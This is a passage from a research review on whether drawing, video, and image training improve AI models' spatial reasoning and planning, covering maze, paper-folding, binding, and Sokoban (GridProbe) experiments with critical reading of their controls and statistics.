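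On paper folding, the version that drew needed less than a quarter as many training examples to match the one that used words. With the cubes, more than half the views it drew had the right shape, while the views the other version wrote in symbols were almost always wrong. Further training with rewards improved all the versions but did not close the gap.

Wu and colleagues explain the pattern with an upper limit on how much the drawings can reduce uncertainty about the next step:

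benefit ≤ min[ I(drawings; situations), I(next step; situations and earlier steps) ]

I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, the number of bits that knowing one provides about the other. The drawings can't help by more than the information they provide about the situation, or by more than the information the situation provides about the next step. In a 5×5 maze, only the player's position changes, and "row 2, column 4" fully specifies it in log₂ 25, or about 4.6, bits. A half-unfolded sheet of paper with several holes is much harder to describe in words.

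Even the phrase may be unnecessary. The researchers trained BAGEL on maze solutions in which a marker replaced every position, and they could then recover the missing positions almost perfectly from the network's internal numbers. They could also recover them to some extent before the maze training, but not at all from an untrained network. So BAGEL represented its position in the maze internally, without writing or drawing it.

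The advantage of pictures is less certain for two of the tasks, the bouncing ball and the changing objects. For these, the researchers didn't train a version that wrote out positions in words, because they thought it unsuitable without outside tools. Reasoning with drawings therefore did better than reasoning that left the situation unstated, but it wasn't tested against careful written descriptions. A language model that can run a program could calculate where the ball goes.

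Xu and colleagues interfered with a model's drawings to test whether it really uses them. The model alternates between text and pictures, and they had trained it on their puzzles.

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.638 |
| Reword the instructions | 0.640 |
| Flip or rotate the puzzle | 0.613 |
| Remove the written steps | 0.533 |
| Make the written steps false | 0.530 |
| Add heavy noise to the intermediate pictures | 0.190 |
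| Remove the intermediate pictures | 0.099 |

The researchers conclude that the model reasons mainly through the pictures, with the words only supporting them. The model clearly depends on the pictures, but a picture can record a solution as well as help find it. If the model draws each picture by altering the previous one, removing the previous one would ruin the result however the model had chosen its move. Changing the examples before training gave more convincing evidence. Replacing their written steps with meaningless text barely changed the score (0.629), but reducing the series of pictures to one lowered it to 0.527. Even this result applies mainly to puzzles of this sort, since the designers deliberately picked tasks that are hard to solve in words.

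Ren, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *UniVR*, left out the written reasoning altogether. Their model receives a picture and an instruction and answers with a series of pictures that carry out the task, such as folding clothes or solving a puzzle. After learning from examples, it trains on rewards. A vision-language model gives each series an overall score G, and a separate score S for the stretch where the model's different attempts diverge most. The reward is

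G − 2 × |G − S|

A series that scores 0.8 overall but only 0.5 on the uncertain part gets 0.2, so the model gains little from reaching a good final picture through impossible steps.

This training raised the average score from 39.8 to 58.2 out of 100. A pair of commercial models, in which Gemini 3 Pro reasons in words and an image generator draws the result, scored 66.1 without training on these tasks. The model that reasoned only in pictures led only on handling objects with a robot, where it scored 68.0 and the best commercial pair scored 67.9. Of the five such pairs tested, all beat the picture-only model at puzzles and four beat it at search. Another vision-language model assigned these scores, and Ren and colleagues warn that such judges can miss physically impossible steps.

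Pictures seem to help most when a situation has a complicated shape that changes from step to step, but this is different from supplying the rule. BAGEL learned to draw an unfolding sheet from examples made for that purpose, and video models trained on puzzles still lose much of their skill when the kind of puzzle changes.

### Is solving a maze planning?

A video model that solves mazes may be looking ahead, or it may have only learned what a solved maze looks like. There are some signs of search. When Xu and colleagues inspected the unfinished video at each step as a model removed the noise, they saw several possible routes appear early on and all but one fade away. But a model that had only learned how routes usually look might also start with several faint ones and sharpen the most likely.

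Mazes are an easy case because the walls don't move. If a maze has no loops, one can solve it by blocking off every dead end, then every new dead end this creates, until only the route remains. Each step requires looking at only a small part of the picture. A network that learned this procedure would have a rule that works in mazes of any size, but it would never have to predict the result of an action. The procedure would not work in a game such as Sokoban, where each push of a box changes which moves are possible.

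Random choices can also solve a small maze fairly often. Suppose the route passes three forks with two branches each. A player who stays in the corridors and picks branches at random would succeed one time in eight, and at least once in ten attempts about 74% of the time. That is close to Veo 3's 78%. Veo 2 failed mainly because it made illegal moves early in the video, so much of Veo 3's improvement may have come from learning to stay between the walls. Researchers could check this by comparing Veo 3's results with those of a random player that obeys the rules on the same mazes.

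*Reasoning via Video* (2025) scored video models separately on following a maze's rules, such as staying between the walls, and on keeping the picture of the maze intact. On mazes with traps, Google's Veo 3.1 preserved the maze better than ByteDance's Seedance 1.0 (82.2 against 64.3) but followed the rules less well (1.5 against 2.4).

Flipping the picture, as Xu and colleagues did, shows that a model hasn't memorised particular puzzles, but it doesn't separate planning from appearance, because a flipped maze looks like any other maze. A better control would use pairs of mazes that differ by one piece of wall but have completely different correct routes. A model that relies on appearance should tend to draw nearly the same route in both. Other pairs could keep the picture and change the rule, for example by forbidding the player to cross blue squares. Some mazes should have no solution, to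 test whether the model stops or goes through a wall.

Another useful test is whether a model's right answers depend on the abilities they should require. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025), in *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models*, tested this with six vision-language models that watched a video and said whether an object would reach its goal. GPT-4o was right 56.3% of the time when it also correctly answered questions about the object's motion and position, and 54.4% of the time when it missed at least one. For OpenAI's o1 the figures were 60.1% and 48.6%. These small differences suggest that the models often reached the right answer without understanding the scene. But guessing gives 50% on a yes-or-no question, so many of the right answers were probably luck. The method would be more informative for a model that usually succeeds.

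## What adding images and video to training changed in text reasoning, 2026

Video models show how visual training affects performance on visual puzzles. When Herd said that language models needed more multimodal training, he raised the separate question of whether visual training also helps with problems that contain no pictures. In 2026 several teams tried to answer this question by training models with and without images or video and testing them on text.

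### Why released models cannot settle the question

*Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) compared text-only versions of Alibaba's released Qwen language models with versions that also read images. It tested three generations of these pairs on lists of statements such as "Mary lives in Paris". The models had to say where a certain person lived or, in a harder task, where the person who liked a certain food lived. The versions with vision usually did better, and their advantage grew as the lists got longer. In the latest generation, the version with vision scored 76.0% and the text-only version 62.6%.

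Images are only one possible reason for the difference. The version with vision went through extra training, which would have included captions and other text, and its developers may also have changed later training stages. Outsiders can't separate these causes because the company has not fully published its training data. Other comparisons have found the opposite effect. Buzeta and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which visual training made some models worse at mathematics.

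Released models may also understate what images can teach, because most developers add images to a finished language model. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, researchers trained models on 1 trillion tokens in total and varied how much text came before the first image. The later the images came, the worse the models did at nearly every visual task. In a related experiment, models that started on images late also paid less attention to them, which the researchers call "vision laziness".

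### Video and the prediction of text

Tong and colleagues avoided these problems by training models from scratch. They trained a text-only baseline on 520 billion tokens of web text, and the other models on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of visual data. For one of these models, the visual data was raw video without captions.

They measured how well each model predicted new text, using perplexity:

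perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

A model with a perplexity of 16 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Adding video slightly improved perplexity on unused pages from the same web collection, but slightly worsened it on a private collection of notes that had less in common with the training text.

Captioned images did more harm than video. Tong and colleagues suspect this is because the captions differ from ordinary web text. The captions that differed most harmed prediction most.

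A model can learn from a huge amount of video and still predict text about as well as before. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because perplexity is an average over all tokens and most tokens don't depend on a difficult inference. A model could get much better at mazes without any visible change in perplexity. The models with visual data had also trained on twice as many tokens. Another 520 billion tokens of text would probably have improved text prediction far more than the video did.

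Tong and colleagues also tested planning, using navigation. The model gets a camera view and a movement written as text, and predicts the next view. They report that this ability came mainly from general training data, such as video, and much less from footage made for navigation. This supports the hope that video will teach models how the world changes. But because the model predicts images, the result doesn't show that it can reason better about a route described in words.

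In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, researchers trained models on 50 billion tokens of text and 50 billion tokens of images, varying only the kind of image. The table compares each model's text perplexity with that of a model trained on the text alone.

| Images added | Change in text perplexity |
|---|---|
| Plain backgrounds of a single colour | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video clips | +0.052 |
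| Photographs | +0.075 |

Adding images of blank rectangles to training improved text prediction, while adding photographs made it worse. Blank rectangles contain no information about objects, space or physics, so visual training can evidently improve text prediction without teaching a model anything about the world. The researchers think that simple images leave most of the network's capacity for text, while photographs use capacity that text needs.

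Extra processing doesn't explain the benefit, because a model that processed images without learning from them did about as well as one that had no images. The design of the network mattered more. Blank images lowered perplexity when text and images had separate feed-forward layers (the parts of a network that process each token on its own) but shared the rest, and raised it by 0.272 when they shared everything.

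These effects are small, around 1% of the perplexity in the longer training runs, and the researchers used a single random seed throughout. Their results for video differ slightly from those of Tong and colleagues, but both studies found an effect close to zero, so the difference may not be meaningful.

The same researchers also tested the models on 11 language tests. Adding up to 200 billion tokens of captioned images to 50 billion tokens of text lowered the scores slightly, and training the model to generate images left them roughly unchanged. Adding text helped visual understanding much more, improving it on every group of tests.

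### Mazes and maps described in words

In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, researchers from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent looked for changes in particular abilities. They trained models in six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters (the internal numbers a model uses to process a given token). Every model was trained on 250 billion tokens of text, and some were also trained on 25, 50 or 75 billion tokens from captioned images and documents with pictures. None started from an existing language model or vision encoder.

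Adding images to training made little difference, on average, to scores on the 16 text-only tests. The largest model scored 44.8% without images and 46.0% with the most images, while the next largest scored 37.3% and 36.7%.

The researchers did find an improvement on the maze and map questions from SpatialEval, given entirely in words.

| Active parameters | Text only | 25 billion multimodal tokens added | 50 billion added | 75 billion added |
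|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 28.2% | 28.4% | 27.8% | 27.9% |
| 128 million | 27.9% | 26.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| 340 million | 26.4% | 35.4% | 30.2% | 32.4% |
| 590 million | 29.9% | 32.9% | 36.1% | 38.9% |
| 874 million | 32.7% | 35.0% | 38.0% | 33.1% |
| 3 billion | 36.0% | 39.3% | 38.0% | 41.4% |

In the four larger sizes, all twelve models trained with images beat the text-only model of the same size. This is unlikely to be luck, even though the three models of each size share a baseline. The table only partly supports the researchers' further conclusion that the advantage grows with model size. The two smallest sizes gained almost nothing, but from 340 million parameters upwards the average gains were 6.2, 6.1, 2.7 and 3.6 points, which show no sign of growth beyond 340 million.

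A more serious problem is the compute confound, which arises because one model gets images and more training at the same time. The computing power needed to train a model is roughly

C = 6ND

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens. With N fixed, a model that trains on 325 billion tokens uses 30% more computing power than one that trains on 250 billion. Some of its advantage may come from training longer.

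The added data also included captions, which often say where things are. The models learned only by predicting text tokens, so a model trained with images got extra practice on this text. The researchers did not train a model on the captions without the pictures, and such a model might have improved at maps too.

The published scores allow a rough check of the first problem, because they include results for the 3-billion-parameter models after every 25 billion tokens. The scores vary a lot from test to test. The text-only model scored 40.3% after 225 billion tokens and 36.0% after 250 billion, so it is better to average several tests than to rely on the last.

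Images helped when the models were compared after training on the same amount of text. Over roughly the last 75 billion text tokens, the text-only model averaged 38.1% and the model trained on the most images averaged 41.5%. The advantage nearly disappeared when the total amount of training was the same. Between 175 and 250 billion total tokens, the text-only model again averaged 38.1%, while the models trained with images averaged 39.1%, 35.0% and 39.0%, in order of how many images they had.

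The models with images had been trained on less text at that point. The one with the most images had been trained on about 190 billion text tokens, compared with 250 billion for the baseline, and it did at least as well on mazes and maps. So images seem to have been about as useful for these questions as additional text would have been. That helps a developer who is running out of text, but it doesn't show that the model learned something from images that it couldn't have learned from text.

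Training on images was a worse use of computing power than training on text for predicting ordinary text. The study estimated how much more total training a model with some multimodal data needs to predict text as well as a text-only model.

| Multimodal tokens per 10 text tokens | Extra training needed | Extra training needed if images were useless for text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 10% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 20% |
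| 3 | 16.9% | 30% |

Based on these figures, computing power spent on multimodal data improved text prediction between a third and a half as much as the same power spent on text.

### How pictures can break a shortcut

Buzeta and colleagues wanted to know how images could improve performance on text at all. Large models are too complicated to answer this easily, so they trained small transformers from scratch on one task. Suppose the model reads:

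- Red circle, green triangle, blue star.
- The triangle is item C, the star is item A, and the circle is item B.
- Which item is green?

The answer is C. To find it, the model has to track which property belongs to which thing. Researchers call this binding, and the model can do it in two ways.

With positional binding, the model records that green and the triangle were both in the second pair, then picks the item linked to "second". It gets the right answer without connecting green with the triangle. With symbolic binding, the model links green to the triangle and uses that link to find item C, wherever the pair appeared in the list.

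Both methods work on short lists, but positional binding works less well on long ones. If a model was trained only on lists of up to eight shapes, for example, its training included no twelfth position.

The models trained only on text were perfect on lists of up to eight shapes but averaged 37.2% on longer lists. The researchers then continued training them with pictures of coloured shapes in place of the first line, while the rest of the problem stayed in words. After a return to training mostly on text, the models scored 69.5% on the longer written lists, although they had still never trained with more than eight shapes.

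Images might have helped only because they make sequences longer. An image encoder can turn one picture into 196 tokens, which gives the model practice with positions far into a sequence. To test this, Buzeta and colleagues trained other models on text with 100 meaningless tokens between each pair of words. They also tested which kind of binding each model used. They chose two lists for which the two kinds would lead to different answers, copied some of the model's activations from its run on one list into its run on the other, and checked which answer the model gave.

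| Training | Accuracy on longer lists | Main kind of binding |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% | Positional |
| Text with noise | 57.5% | Mostly positional |
| Text and images | 69.5% | Symbolic |
| Text and images, then noise | 83.6% | Symbolic |

According to Buzeta and colleagues, the change happens because a shape can appear anywhere in a picture. Its location doesn't help predict the answer, so positional binding stops working and the model has to learn another method, which it keeps using when it returns to text.

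If that explanation is right, pictures helped the transformers much as the size and number games helped four-year-olds, by making an easy but unreliable feature useless. The benefit would come from the pictures' lack of a fixed order rather than from what they show, so some kind of text without a fixed order might work just as well. Buzeta and colleagues leave open which properties of images matter.

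The image-trained models had two other advantages, which the paper describes in an appendix. They started from the models trained with noise, so their 69.5% probably includes some of the benefit of noise. Before seeing any pictures, they also practised a simpler text task, naming the shape that went with a colour, which directly rewards connecting colours with shapes. A better control would have had the same practice and the same amount of further training, but no pictures.

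The results also varied between runs. The researchers did twelve runs with images, combining four random starting points with three image encoders, and excluded one whose training broke down. The averages for noise and for images had standard errors of 6.8 and 3.3 points, so the 12-point gap between them could be due to chance. The 26-point gap between the two groups that finished with noise training is less likely to be due to chance.

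All the image-trained models used symbolic binding, but in different ways. In some, the item ended up carrying the colour, which the model matched with the colour in the question. In others, the model first found the shape that went with the colour and then looked for an item carrying that shape. The method depended on the model's random starting point and its image encoder.

In each generation of Qwen models, the version with vision also relied more on symbolic binding relative to positional binding. The ratio of symbolic to positional binding rose from 1.38 to 1.50 in the oldest pair, from 1.22 to 1.28 in the next and from 1.82 to 2.46 in the newest. But the ratio was already above 1 in the text-only versions, so large language models had learned a good deal of symbolic binding without pictures. Ordinary prose is much less regular than the lists in the experiment, which may be enough to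 keep models from relying on position.

### Removing the visual direction

A model may also use something it learned from images while it reads text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* by removing part of a model's internal activity and checking which abilities got worse.

At each layer, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which one can think of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Zhang and colleagues averaged the representations of text, averaged those of images, and took the direction from one average to the other:

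v = (μ_text − μ_image) / ‖μ_text − μ_image‖

Dividing by the length gives v a length of 1. They then gave the model problems in text and removed the part of each hidden state h that lay along v:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

A case with two dimensions shows what this does. Let v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). Then h · v = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so

h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The new hidden state has no component along v, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The part of h at right angles to v remains.

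The clearest result came from Chameleon-7B, a Meta model that handles text and images as tokens from one shared vocabulary. Removing the direction at its fifth layer lowered its accuracy by 27.6 points on problems about following written directions, but raised it by 5.6 points on logical expressions such as "not True or False". Neither kind of problem contained an image. Removing any of 101 random directions from the early layers had no comparable effect, so the changes weren't just the result of general damage to the model. Putting some of the removed information back at the next layer restored 8 points of the lost accuracy.

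Chameleon-7B therefore uses this direction to follow route instructions in text, but this doesn't show that visual training made it better at the task. Sighted people may picture a room when they work out a route, but Kelli worked out routes without ever having seen a room. A text-only model might likewise have learned to navigate equally well by another method. Zhang and colleagues' removal experiment used models that were already trained, so it can't show how those models would have turned out without images.

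To test whether visual training had created the direction, Zhang and colleagues removed it from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model with a similar design. Navigation accuracy fell by only 2 points, so they concluded that visual training introduced the effect in Chameleon. That is possible, but a direction found in one network may mean nothing in another that was trained separately, and they found that these directions don't generally carry over between families of models.

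Qwen's text-only and visual versions are closely related, which makes them a better comparison, and they gave a different result. Removing the direction found in Qwen2.5-VL from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B lowered scores on spatial problems by 18.5 points more than scores on logical ones. In the next generation, the difference was about 34 points in the text-only version and 30 points in the version with vision, although removal also lowered all of the text-only version's scores by about 5 points. Apparently, text had already given these models much of the structure, and visual training made it more specialised.

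There were other exceptions among the ten models:

- Qwen3-VL-8B barely got worse at navigation. The effect appeared on questions about coloured objects, and some problems with little spatial content suffered too.
- Chameleon-30B showed no effect until the researchers recalculated the direction from real images. Removing the new direction then had a large effect, deeper in the network.
- BAGEL lost 53.6 points on school mathematics problems and 25.2 points on a logic test, so what the researchers removed was not only spatial.

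The first direction for Chameleon-30B may have been a bad estimate, as Zhang and colleagues believe. But trying several directions, layers and strengths also makes researchers more likely to find one that gives the expected pattern. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues chose the strength on half of the problems and checked it on the other half, where the effects also appeared.

Even in models where the effect is clear, it extends beyond spatial problems. Non-spatial problems that require tracking 8 to 12 changes also partly depend on the same direction. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so does remembering which visual property belongs to which object. This overlaps with what Buzeta and colleagues found about binding, and it suggests that "visual" may be too narrow a name for what the direction represents.

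BAGEL and a similar model, Janus-Pro, process images differently when they generate them and when they interpret them, so each has two such directions. Only the direction from image generation had a selective effect on spatial problems. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that learning to generate images did not improve language scores. Both results can be true, because a model may use what it learned from generating images without becoming better overall.

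### Imagining a kitchen

*APIVOT* (Jin, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to plan for a robot in a simulated kitchen. The robot might have to put leftovers into containers and fit them all into a nearly full fridge. A plan can make sense in words ("open the fridge, put the bowl inside") and still fail because the bowl doesn't fit.

The model, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, reasons in words but can insert "visual thoughts" between them. These are short runs of hidden states that the researchers trained to resemble an image encoder's representation of the kitchen after the next step, and they can't be viewed as pictures. The model can then use them when choosing where to put things.

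To find out how much the visual thoughts contributed, Jin and colleagues trained another version to reason about the same tasks only in words.

| Model | Plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Before training on kitchen tasks | 18% |
| Trained to reason in words | 24% |
| Trained to reason in words and visual thoughts | 42% |

Visual thoughts improved performance three times as much as training in words alone. The model's lead over the strongest competing methods grew from 7 to 17 points as the spaces became more crowded, which is where one would expect a picture to help. The model also succeeded most often on longer tasks that combined the two kinds it had practised, at 36.5% against 31.1% for the runner-up.

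This is good evidence that predicting a scene can help a model plan, but it is not evidence of transfer to text, because the planner gets an image of the kitchen at every step and the test was about fitting objects into spaces. The version with visual thoughts trained on images of how the kitchen should look after each step, and the version that reasoned in words did not. The visual version's advantage might therefore come partly from learning to predict what happens next, whatever form the prediction takes.

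The model learned to use visual thoughts selectively. It used them for about half of the steps where space was limited or a careless placement would cause trouble later, and for none of the steps it classified as needing no geometry. A version that always used visual thoughts succeeded somewhat more often, but the selective one reached 91% of its performance with 39% fewer tokens.

### How far the gains reach

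In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, the largest model's final scores on individual tests don't show benefits from images in mathematics and logic as well as in mazes. If images improved reasoning in general, the benefits should appear in all three.

| Test | Text only | 25 billion multimodal tokens added | 50 billion added | 75 billion added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Hard) | 45.0% | 43.6% | 45.4% | 40.8% |
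| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 48.8% | 50.5% | 53.9% | 52.4% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 26.7% | 25.6% | 25.4% | 26.3% |
| Short programs (MBPP+) | 48.7% | 54.0% | 51.9% | 54.2% |

The gains in school mathematics and programming are as large as some of the gains on mazes and maps, but much less consistent across model sizes. With the most images added, all five smaller models got worse at writing short programs, and two of the five got worse at school mathematics. Scores on competition mathematics hardly changed, and the mixed reasoning score was lowest in the model with the most images.

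Relations seem to carry over between some visual tasks. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* used simple computer-drawn scenes and removed one concept at a time from the examples that taught a model to draw, while keeping it in the captions and questions that taught the model to understand pictures. The model could still draw a missing spatial relation, size or number of objects better than a model that had never been trained on the concept, but it failed completely when the missing concept was a colour or a shape.

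This may seem surprising, since colours and shapes are easier to see than relations. The captions and questions described the relations in words, and the drawing instructions were also in words, so language may have helped the model transfer the relations from one task to the other. Learning to draw improved the model's understanding of counting a little, and of size and position hardly at all.

Together, the six studies provide evidence that visual training helps with some spatial problems and, in small models, with binding. They don't show that it improves reasoning in general, and even the gain on spatial problems in text shrinks when the text-only model gets equal training. None gave a relational matching task or a sliding puzzle in words to two models that differed only in visual training, so they don't test Herd's prediction about such puzzles.

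## Where planning fails in late 2026

Another way to study planning failures is to take finished models and find the step at which they go wrong. In *Lost in the Grid* (November 2026), Zhang and colleagues do this with a benchmark called GridProbe, whose main task is Sokoban, a game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them.

### The same board as a picture and as text

A program made the 225 Sokoban levels by starting with every box on a goal and pulling the boxes away, so every level has a solution. The boards are 6, 8 or 10 squares wide, with one to three boxes. The program solves a typical level in 19 moves, and a model may use up to three times as many moves as the program. In the one-turn setting, the model writes its whole solution at once. In the interactive setting, it makes up to three moves per turn and receives the new board before continuing.

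Four smaller tests cover the abilities that the game depends on:

- **Recognition:** name what is in a marked square.
- **Location:** give the row and column of a marked square.
- **One-step prediction:** work out whether a move is a walk, a push or one of three kinds of blocked move.
- **Tracking:** give the player's position after each of 5 to 20 moves.

The model gets each board once as a picture and once as rows of text characters, with the rest of the question almost unchanged. For each task, the accuracy with text minus the accuracy with the image shows how much accuracy the model loses by having to read a picture. Errors that remain with text must have another cause, but the model may still be misreading the board, because it has to locate squares in a text grid too. In the text version of the recognition test, a second grid shows which square to name. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, an open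 model from Alibaba, got only 27.5% of these questions right, but its score rose to 85.8% when the researchers put brackets around the square on the board itself.

Zhang and colleagues also made a maze game with the same artwork but no boxes. Planning is easier there because the player can always walk back.

### Leading models get stuck

The researchers tested two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, along with five smaller open ones. The table shows how many levels the commercial models solved.

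| Model and setting | Sokoban, image | Sokoban, text | Maze, image | Maze, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1, one turn | 61.8% | 66.2% | 89.3% | 82.2% |
| GPT-6.1, interactive | 81.3% | 85.3% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, one turn | 82.2% | 80.0% | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, interactive | 87.1% | 84.0% | 100% | 100% |

Replacing the picture with text made little difference to either model's Sokoban score. GPT-6.1 scored about 4 points lower with pictures than with text in both settings. With this many levels, the true difference in the interactive setting could plausibly be anywhere from 2 points in favor of pictures to 10 points in favor of text, so pictures may still do some harm. On mazes, GPT-6.1 did better with pictures. It also predicted single moves in the maze correctly 98% of the time from pictures and 87% from text. GPT-6.1 therefore seems to benefit somewhat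 from a drawing, as people do and the models of 2024 mostly did not.

The two models failed 140 interactive Sokoban levels, counting both pictures and text, and 131 of those ended in a deadlock, where a push that can't be undone makes the level impossible to win. For example, if the player pushes a box against the top wall, the box can then only slide left and right, because the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it down. If there is no goal along that wall, the level is lost.

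These mistakes differ from those in the 2025 sliding puzzle, where models moved pieces diagonally or lost track of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the right final position on all 240 of its tracking questions with pictures, so it can follow moves chosen for it, but it sometimes chooses bad moves itself. GPT-6.1 tracked less accurately, at 88%, which may be why it gained much more from seeing the new board after every few moves. With pictures, this interactive setting raised its score by 19.5 points over answering in one turn, compared with 4.9 points for Gemini.

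Zhang and colleagues conclude that the commercial models are limited by their search for a plan. They infer this by elimination, since none of their tests measures search directly, but the effect of adding boxes supports the conclusion. Extra boxes make plans longer and add pushes that can go wrong, however well the model sees the level. Working in one turn from pictures, GPT-6.1 solved 79% of levels with one box and 45% of levels with three. From text, it solved 77% and 53%.

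Some of these failures may involve something simpler than search. When GPT-6.1 worked in one turn from pictures, it reached a deadlock on 37 levels, and on 24 of those it had pushed a box into a corner or against a wall. A player can avoid most such mistakes without looking many moves ahead, by checking before each push whether the box could still reach a goal. The models in Sotala's examples could state the rule against diagonal moves but still broke it. GPT-6.1 may likewise be able to state that corners are dangerous but fail to check for them, though GridProbe doesn't test this.

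The commercial models' accurate perception also depends on how clear the picture is. On maze boards drawn in flat colours without grid lines, GPT-6.1 located only 43% of the marked squares. Printing row and column numbers beside the board raised this to 89%. The researchers also used the realistic pictures of stacked blocks from *VSP*, the 2025 benchmark on which the best of six models had solved fewer than half of the problems needing seven or more moves. On 200 problems needing up to seven moves, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 100% from pictures and 99.5% from text. GPT-6.1 scored 82.0% from pictures and 91.5% from text, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

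### Visual cost in a smaller model

All five open models solved almost no Sokoban levels from pictures in one turn. The best was Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an Alibaba model with about 8 billion parameters that reasons at length before answering, which solved 1.3%. It did much better with text, so working from pictures substantially lowered its score.

| Game and setting | Image | Text | Visual cost | Cost as a share of the text score |
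|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, one turn | 1.3% | 8.9% | 7.6 points | 85% |
| Sokoban, interactive | 5.8% | 32.4% | 26.6 points | 82% |
| Maze, one turn | 13.8% | 48.9% | 35.1 points | 72% |
| Maze, interactive | 46.7% | 84.4% | 37.7 points | 45% |

According to the paper's abstract, the loss from visual input grows from 7.6 to 37.7 points when planning is easier. Those figures come from one-turn Sokoban and the interactive maze, so both the game and the setting differ. With the setting held fixed, moving from Sokoban to the maze increases the loss by 27.5 points in one turn (from 7.6 to 35.1) but by only 11.1 points interactively (from 26.6 to 37.7).

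Part of the increase is also arithmetic, because a model that solves 8.9% of levels from text can't lose more than 8.9 points by switching to pictures. As a share of the text score, the loss falls from 85% to 45% across the table. This makes sense, because a player who misreads an interactive maze can see where the last few moves led and go back. The researchers are still right that a very low success rate can hide poor visual perception. In one-turn Sokoban, switching to pictures lowered the score only slightly in points, even though the model then failed most of the few levels it could solve from text.

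The model's main difficulty was counting squares. It gave the correct row and column of a marked square 83.3% of the time from text but only 23.3% from pictures, and nearly half of its wrong answers named a square right next to the correct one. Printed row and column numbers raised its score on pictures to 75.4%. Putting the same numbers beside the maze raised the share of mazes it solved in one turn from 13.8% to 38.7%, with no further training.

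These misreadings caused errors in later steps. The model had also misplaced the player in 78% of the cases where it wrongly predicted the result of a single move from a picture. Typically, it predicted that the player could walk forward when a wall or a box was in the way.

### Knowing a rule without finding where it applies

The other four open models failed one-step prediction even with text. They scored between 20% and 30%, and guessing would score 20%. They may not have known the rules of Sokoban.

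To check, Zhang and colleagues replaced the board with a description of the two squares ahead of the player, for example a box with a wall behind it. Three of the four models then predicted the move correctly 89% to 98% of the time. They could apply the rule that a box can't move into a wall, but they couldn't find the right two squares on a board. The fourth, MiniCPM-V 4.6, stayed at 23% and never predicted a blocked move, so it seems to have lacked the rule.

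Written reasoning mattered a great deal here. The table gives one-step accuracy on boards presented as text for four versions of Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter models.

| | With written reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on text and images | 81.0% | 22.0% |
| Trained on text only | 85.7% | 22.3% |

The versions differ in more than their image training, so this isn't a properly controlled text-only baseline. But reasoning at length was associated with a gain of about 60 points, and image training with no gain. A model evidently doesn't need image training to apply Sokoban's rules to a board.

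Zhang and colleagues give each model a single "primary bottleneck" and check the rules before vision, which can hide a second problem. They class the open model InternVL3.5-8B as limited by rules, yet in the interactive maze it succeeded 65.8% of the time from text and 8.9% from pictures. Its trouble with pictures was much more damaging there than its trouble with rules, which it could perhaps work around by trying a move and seeing what happened.

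### Teaching a model to read the board

If misreading boards limited Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's planning, teaching it to read them should improve its planning. The researchers trained it on 20,000 questions about pictures of Sokoban boards, such as what is in a given square or how to write out the board as text. None of the questions mentioned a move, a rule or a plan. The training changed only the parts of the model that process images, not the language model.

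| Task, with pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Locate a marked square | 23.3% | 90.8% |
| Predict one move | 50.0% | 89.3% |
| Track the player | 43.1% | 67.9% |
| Solve Sokoban, interactive | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| Solve the maze, one turn | 13.8% | 67.1% |

The training included no mazes, so the maze result is a striking case of transfer. The model's language part could already solve many mazes but had been working from a garbled version of the board. Similarly, a short game of matching by size helped some of Kroupin and Carey's four-year-olds match relations, although the children's problem was what they looked for.

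Better perception improved the model's Sokoban play by helping it reach the boxes, but did not teach it where to push them. After training, the model still solved fewer levels from pictures than it had from text before training. About 155 of its 225 interactive games ended in a deadlock both before and after training.

Training on solutions did not help. After training on 8,000 levels with the program's solutions, the same model solved 5.3% of interactive levels from pictures, no better than before, and its score from text fell from 32.4% to 18.7%. During training, it got better at predicting the sequences of moves in solutions but solved fewer of the levels set aside for checking. It had apparently learned what solutions look like. It also began to make more moves at a time, which is risky in a game where some moves can't be undone.

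The two kinds of training had used different amounts of data and changed different parts of the model, so the researchers repeated the solution training with 20,000 levels, changing the same image-processing parts as the board-reading training. The model then solved 11.1% of mazes, compared with 67.1% after the board-reading training.

Training in reading taught Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which doesn't write out its reasoning, to locate squares perfectly, but the model still predicted single moves at chance. Adding practice with the rules raised its accuracy on one-step predictions from pictures to 84.3%. The next obstacle was tracking, where it scored 1.5%, and it still solved no levels.

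Zhang and colleagues tested whether the board-reading questions had only taught the models how to number rows and columns. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on the same 20,000 questions with every board written as text. The model then located squares perfectly in text but only 20.8% of the time in pictures, compared with 100% after training on pictures, so it needed to train on images. This control covers only one model's ability to locate squares. The best evidence that the other model's improvement at mazes came from better perception is that its language part never changed.

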